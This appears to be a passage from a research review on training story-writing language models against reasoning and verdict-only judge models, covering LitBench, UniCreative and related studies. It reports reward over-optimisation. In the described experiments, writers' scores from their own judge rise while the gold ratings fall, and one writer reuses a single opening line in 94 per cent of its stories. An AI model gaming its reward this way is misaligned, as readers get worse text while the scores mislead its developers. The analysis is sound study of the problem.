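The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But the intervals cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each row comes from a single training run of each kind, so training the same writers again might change some of the results. Half of the settings use 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in one of those judges could affect four rows.

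Writing models trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. Their ratings fell by an average of 130 points from peak to end, compared with 60 for the verdict-only runs.

A second experiment compared versions of one reasoning judge from different stages of its training. The judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of fixed pairs after 250 steps and on 82.3 per cent after 300 steps. But training against the 250-step version produced the better writing model, so a developer who selected the judge by accuracy would have chosen the wrong version.

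Static accuracy measures how many pairs a judge gets right, but the effect of its mistakes on training depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose one judge gets 20 per cent of pairs wrong at random, and another gets 10 per cent wrong but always in favour of stories with a twist. The first judge's mistakes partly cancel out because they push the writing model in many directions, while the second's teach it to add twists. Raychev's group showed mathematically that two judges with the same error rate can produce different updates, but had no data to test whether this explains their results.

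Because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, written reasoning may not be what made the difference.

### Larger judges and untrained judges

Larger judges led to higher-rated writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, verdict-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. At those ratings, the gold judge would prefer stories from the writer trained with the largest judge over those from the writer trained with the smallest about 79 per cent of the time. Doubling the writer's size instead, while keeping the 4-billion-parameter judge, gave a similar peak of 1,736.

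This is useful to developers because they pay for the judge only during training, while a larger writer costs more every time it is used. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

The result fits Gao's finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. It is also surprising, because adding parameters did not significantly change the accuracy of LitBench's verdict-only models on fixed pairs. Size may improve a judge in ways that this accuracy doesn't measure. Alternatively, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge may simply be better at reproducing the preferences of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that rates the results.

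With reasoning judges, the ratings of larger writing models peaked and began to fall earlier. The two smallest models peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the ratings alone don't show this.

The group also compared trained judges with the original Qwen3 models. The judge and the writer each had 4 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the trained one did far better, peaking at 961 against 476 for the untrained one.

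The reasoning judges gave a less stable result. The gold judge's rating of the trained judge's writer peaked at 803 at step 320, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the untrained judge's writer. That reversal may be noise, because ten steps earlier the trained judge's writer was ahead by 577 to 414. The fall from 803 is much clearer. Over the same 140 steps, the rating from the writer's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, even though the gold judge would have picked the earlier stories over the later ones about 85 per cent of the time.

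### What the gold ratings miss

A 4-billion-parameter writing model trained against a verdict-only judge of the same size reached its highest rating when 94 per cent of its stories had the same opening line.

Pairwise judging makes repeated openings hard to catch because the judge compares two stories for one prompt, without access to the hundreds of others that start the same way. Once both stories in a pair share an opening, it can't affect which one wins, so training does little to remove it. The gold judge also compares stories one prompt at a time, so it can miss repetition that might annoy a reader by the third story, even if each is enjoyable on its own.

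The ratings also depend on the gold judge, which was not trained on machine-written stories. Nobody has measured how well it predicts which of the trained writing models' stories readers prefer. It gives verdicts without reasoning and belongs to the same model family as the judges it is rating, so it may share preferences with those that also give only verdicts.

Raychev's group ran a small check in which another judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the two kinds of writer at their peaks, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It picked the writer trained against the verdict-only judge in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The combined result, 42 of 80 (52.5 per cent), is inconclusive, with a 95 per cent interval of 42 to 63 per cent.

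The gold ratings predict a much larger advantage. Leads of 135 and 269 points should produce about 60 wins out of 80. Either the gold ratings overstate the difference, or the second judge's verdicts are too inconsistent to show it. The second judge received each pair in only one order, which makes inconsistent verdicts more likely. It also belongs to the Qwen3 family, so it is not a fully independent check.

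*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. The study trained policies with 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges and rated the results with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned high rewards from those judges while their gpt-oss-120b ratings collapsed. With reasoning judges, the gpt-oss-120b ratings peaked higher and then declined less severely.

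One especially relevant difference between the two studies is that OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to reason before answering, whereas Raychev's gold judge gives only a verdict. In both studies, the judges that resembled the gold judge trained the better policies. Having people compare the final stories would show whether that resemblance decided the results.

### A storytelling model judged by people

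*Rewarding Creativity*, published in January 2026, describes training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories. The model had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. It was then fine-tuned on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with a background, an outline and character profiles that language models had reconstructed from the book. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning against the paper's generative reward model, which reasons before choosing between two stories.

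That reward model only compares pairs of stories, so its comparisons had to be converted into rewards for single stories. The writing model generated a group of stories for each prompt, and one of them, chosen at random, served as the reference. Each of the others earned 1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not.

The trainer then adjusted these rewards according to the writing model's confidence in its wording. A win counted half if confidence was high and one and a half times if it was low. A loss counted one and a half times if confidence was high. This reinforces the model's existing habits less strongly, which might also slow over-optimisation.

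Annotators compared the finished writer's stories with others on 300 new prompts. The figures are percentages.

| Compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| A writer trained against a Bradley-Terry model | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |

These are the strongest results for training against a specialised reward model, because people judged the stories and the margins are far larger than chance would produce. The first row is the best measure of what the training added. The lead over Gemini also reflects the writing model's extra reading and its practice on novels.

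The second row combines the effects of the reward model and the confidence adjustment. In a fairer test, the researchers kept the adjustment and changed only the reward model. The writer trained with the generative model won 62.7 per cent of comparisons. The adjustment alone had a smaller effect, with a 58.9 per cent win rate over a version that weighted all rewards equally.

These results don't settle whether a judge should reason. The study's Bradley-Terry model was barely better than guessing at predicting screenwriters' preferences, so training against the much more accurate generative model unsurprisingly produced a better writing model. The October study compared judges that were all reasonably accurate, and small differences in their accuracy were a poor guide to which would train the better writing model.

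The annotators also compared only two stories at a time, so they might not have noticed an opening that the writer used repeatedly.

### UniCreative

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both long and short pieces. Xiaolong Wei also led the study of Chinese greetings. The new reward model first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting, and then picks the better of two texts. It learned from LitBench's pairs and about 6,000 pairs of greetings.

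The 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.7 per cent on LitBench, above the 78 per cent Fein's group reached. The paper describes this figure as agreement with commercial LLM judges, but its scores for those judges are identical to their published accuracy on Reddit votes, so the 80.7 per cent probably also measures accuracy on those votes.

For each request, the writing model produced six texts. Each text scored 2 if the reward model preferred it to another from the group, and −2 if it lost. The trainer subtracted 5 points if the model planned a short piece or failed to plan a long one, and up to 5 more for an unsuitable length. These penalties could outweigh the reward model's preference, since a winning text with only the planning penalty scored −3, below the −2 for a losing text with no penalties.

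The table shows scores before and after training. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, including business and law. The middle columns give scores for its literature and art section.

| Writer | WritingBench, before | After | Literature and art, before | After | Greetings, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.1 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 90.0 |
| 4B | 71.4 | 77.4 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 91.4 |
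| 8B | 77.1 | 82.4 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 68.0 | 93.6 |

Automated scorers, not human readers, measured these gains. A language model fine-tuned as a critic scored the WritingBench responses, and an automatic system that appears to come from the earlier greetings study scored the greetings. The reward model was also trained on that study's data, so the writing model may have learned to produce text that the greeting scorer rates highly.

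It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward model. Wei and colleagues attribute much of the gain on greetings to dropping unnecessary planning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.6 on greetings with its thinking mode off and 68.0 with it on. Training one writing model with only the format and length rules, and another with only the reward model, would separate the two effects.

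Counting the earlier greetings study, two of the four studies that trained writing models for stories or greetings had people judge the results.

### Measuring creativity with a LitBench model

Researchers have also begun to use LitBench models for evaluation. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested whether training two chatbots to flatter users less made them more creative. As part of the evaluation, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on all 43,827 LitBench pairs, using a single consumer graphics card. They used this model to compare stories from each chatbot before and after this training, presenting each pair in both orders.

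The changed version won 88.2 per cent of comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 70.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The November 2026 paper presents these as creativity win rates, but the judge was prompted to choose the story that would get more upvotes on Reddit. Reddit's readers reward wit and a good punchline, which may be signs of creativity but may also just be entertaining.

The group relied on LitBench's own report that a model trained this way agrees with the votes more than 75 per cent of the time. LitBench measured this on pairs of human-written stories, but both stories here are machine-written. Even the larger LitBench model's skill transferred only weakly to machine-written prose.

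Some of the group's checks are reassuring. When they used the same method to remove other behaviours from Llama, the win rates were 4.5, 14.4 and 56.8 per cent, so the judge doesn't favour every altered model. On a separate story benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave higher scores to the less flattering versions, though Llama's average rose only from 40.2 to 42.0.

The best method differs between the two measures. An older way of removing flattery scored slightly higher with Claude, at 42.6, but its LitBench win rate was almost 20 points lower. Win rates can also make a small improvement look large. If every story got slightly better, a consistent judge could produce a win rate near 100 per cent even though readers hardly noticed the change.

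Ling and colleagues did not train their chatbots on the LitBench judge's verdicts, so training could not directly teach the chatbots to exploit the judge's faults. The risk is greater when a writing model is trained against one LitBench model and evaluated with another. Both LitBench models were trained on the same votes, and if both score punchlines too highly, the writing model's extra punchlines will be counted as improvement.
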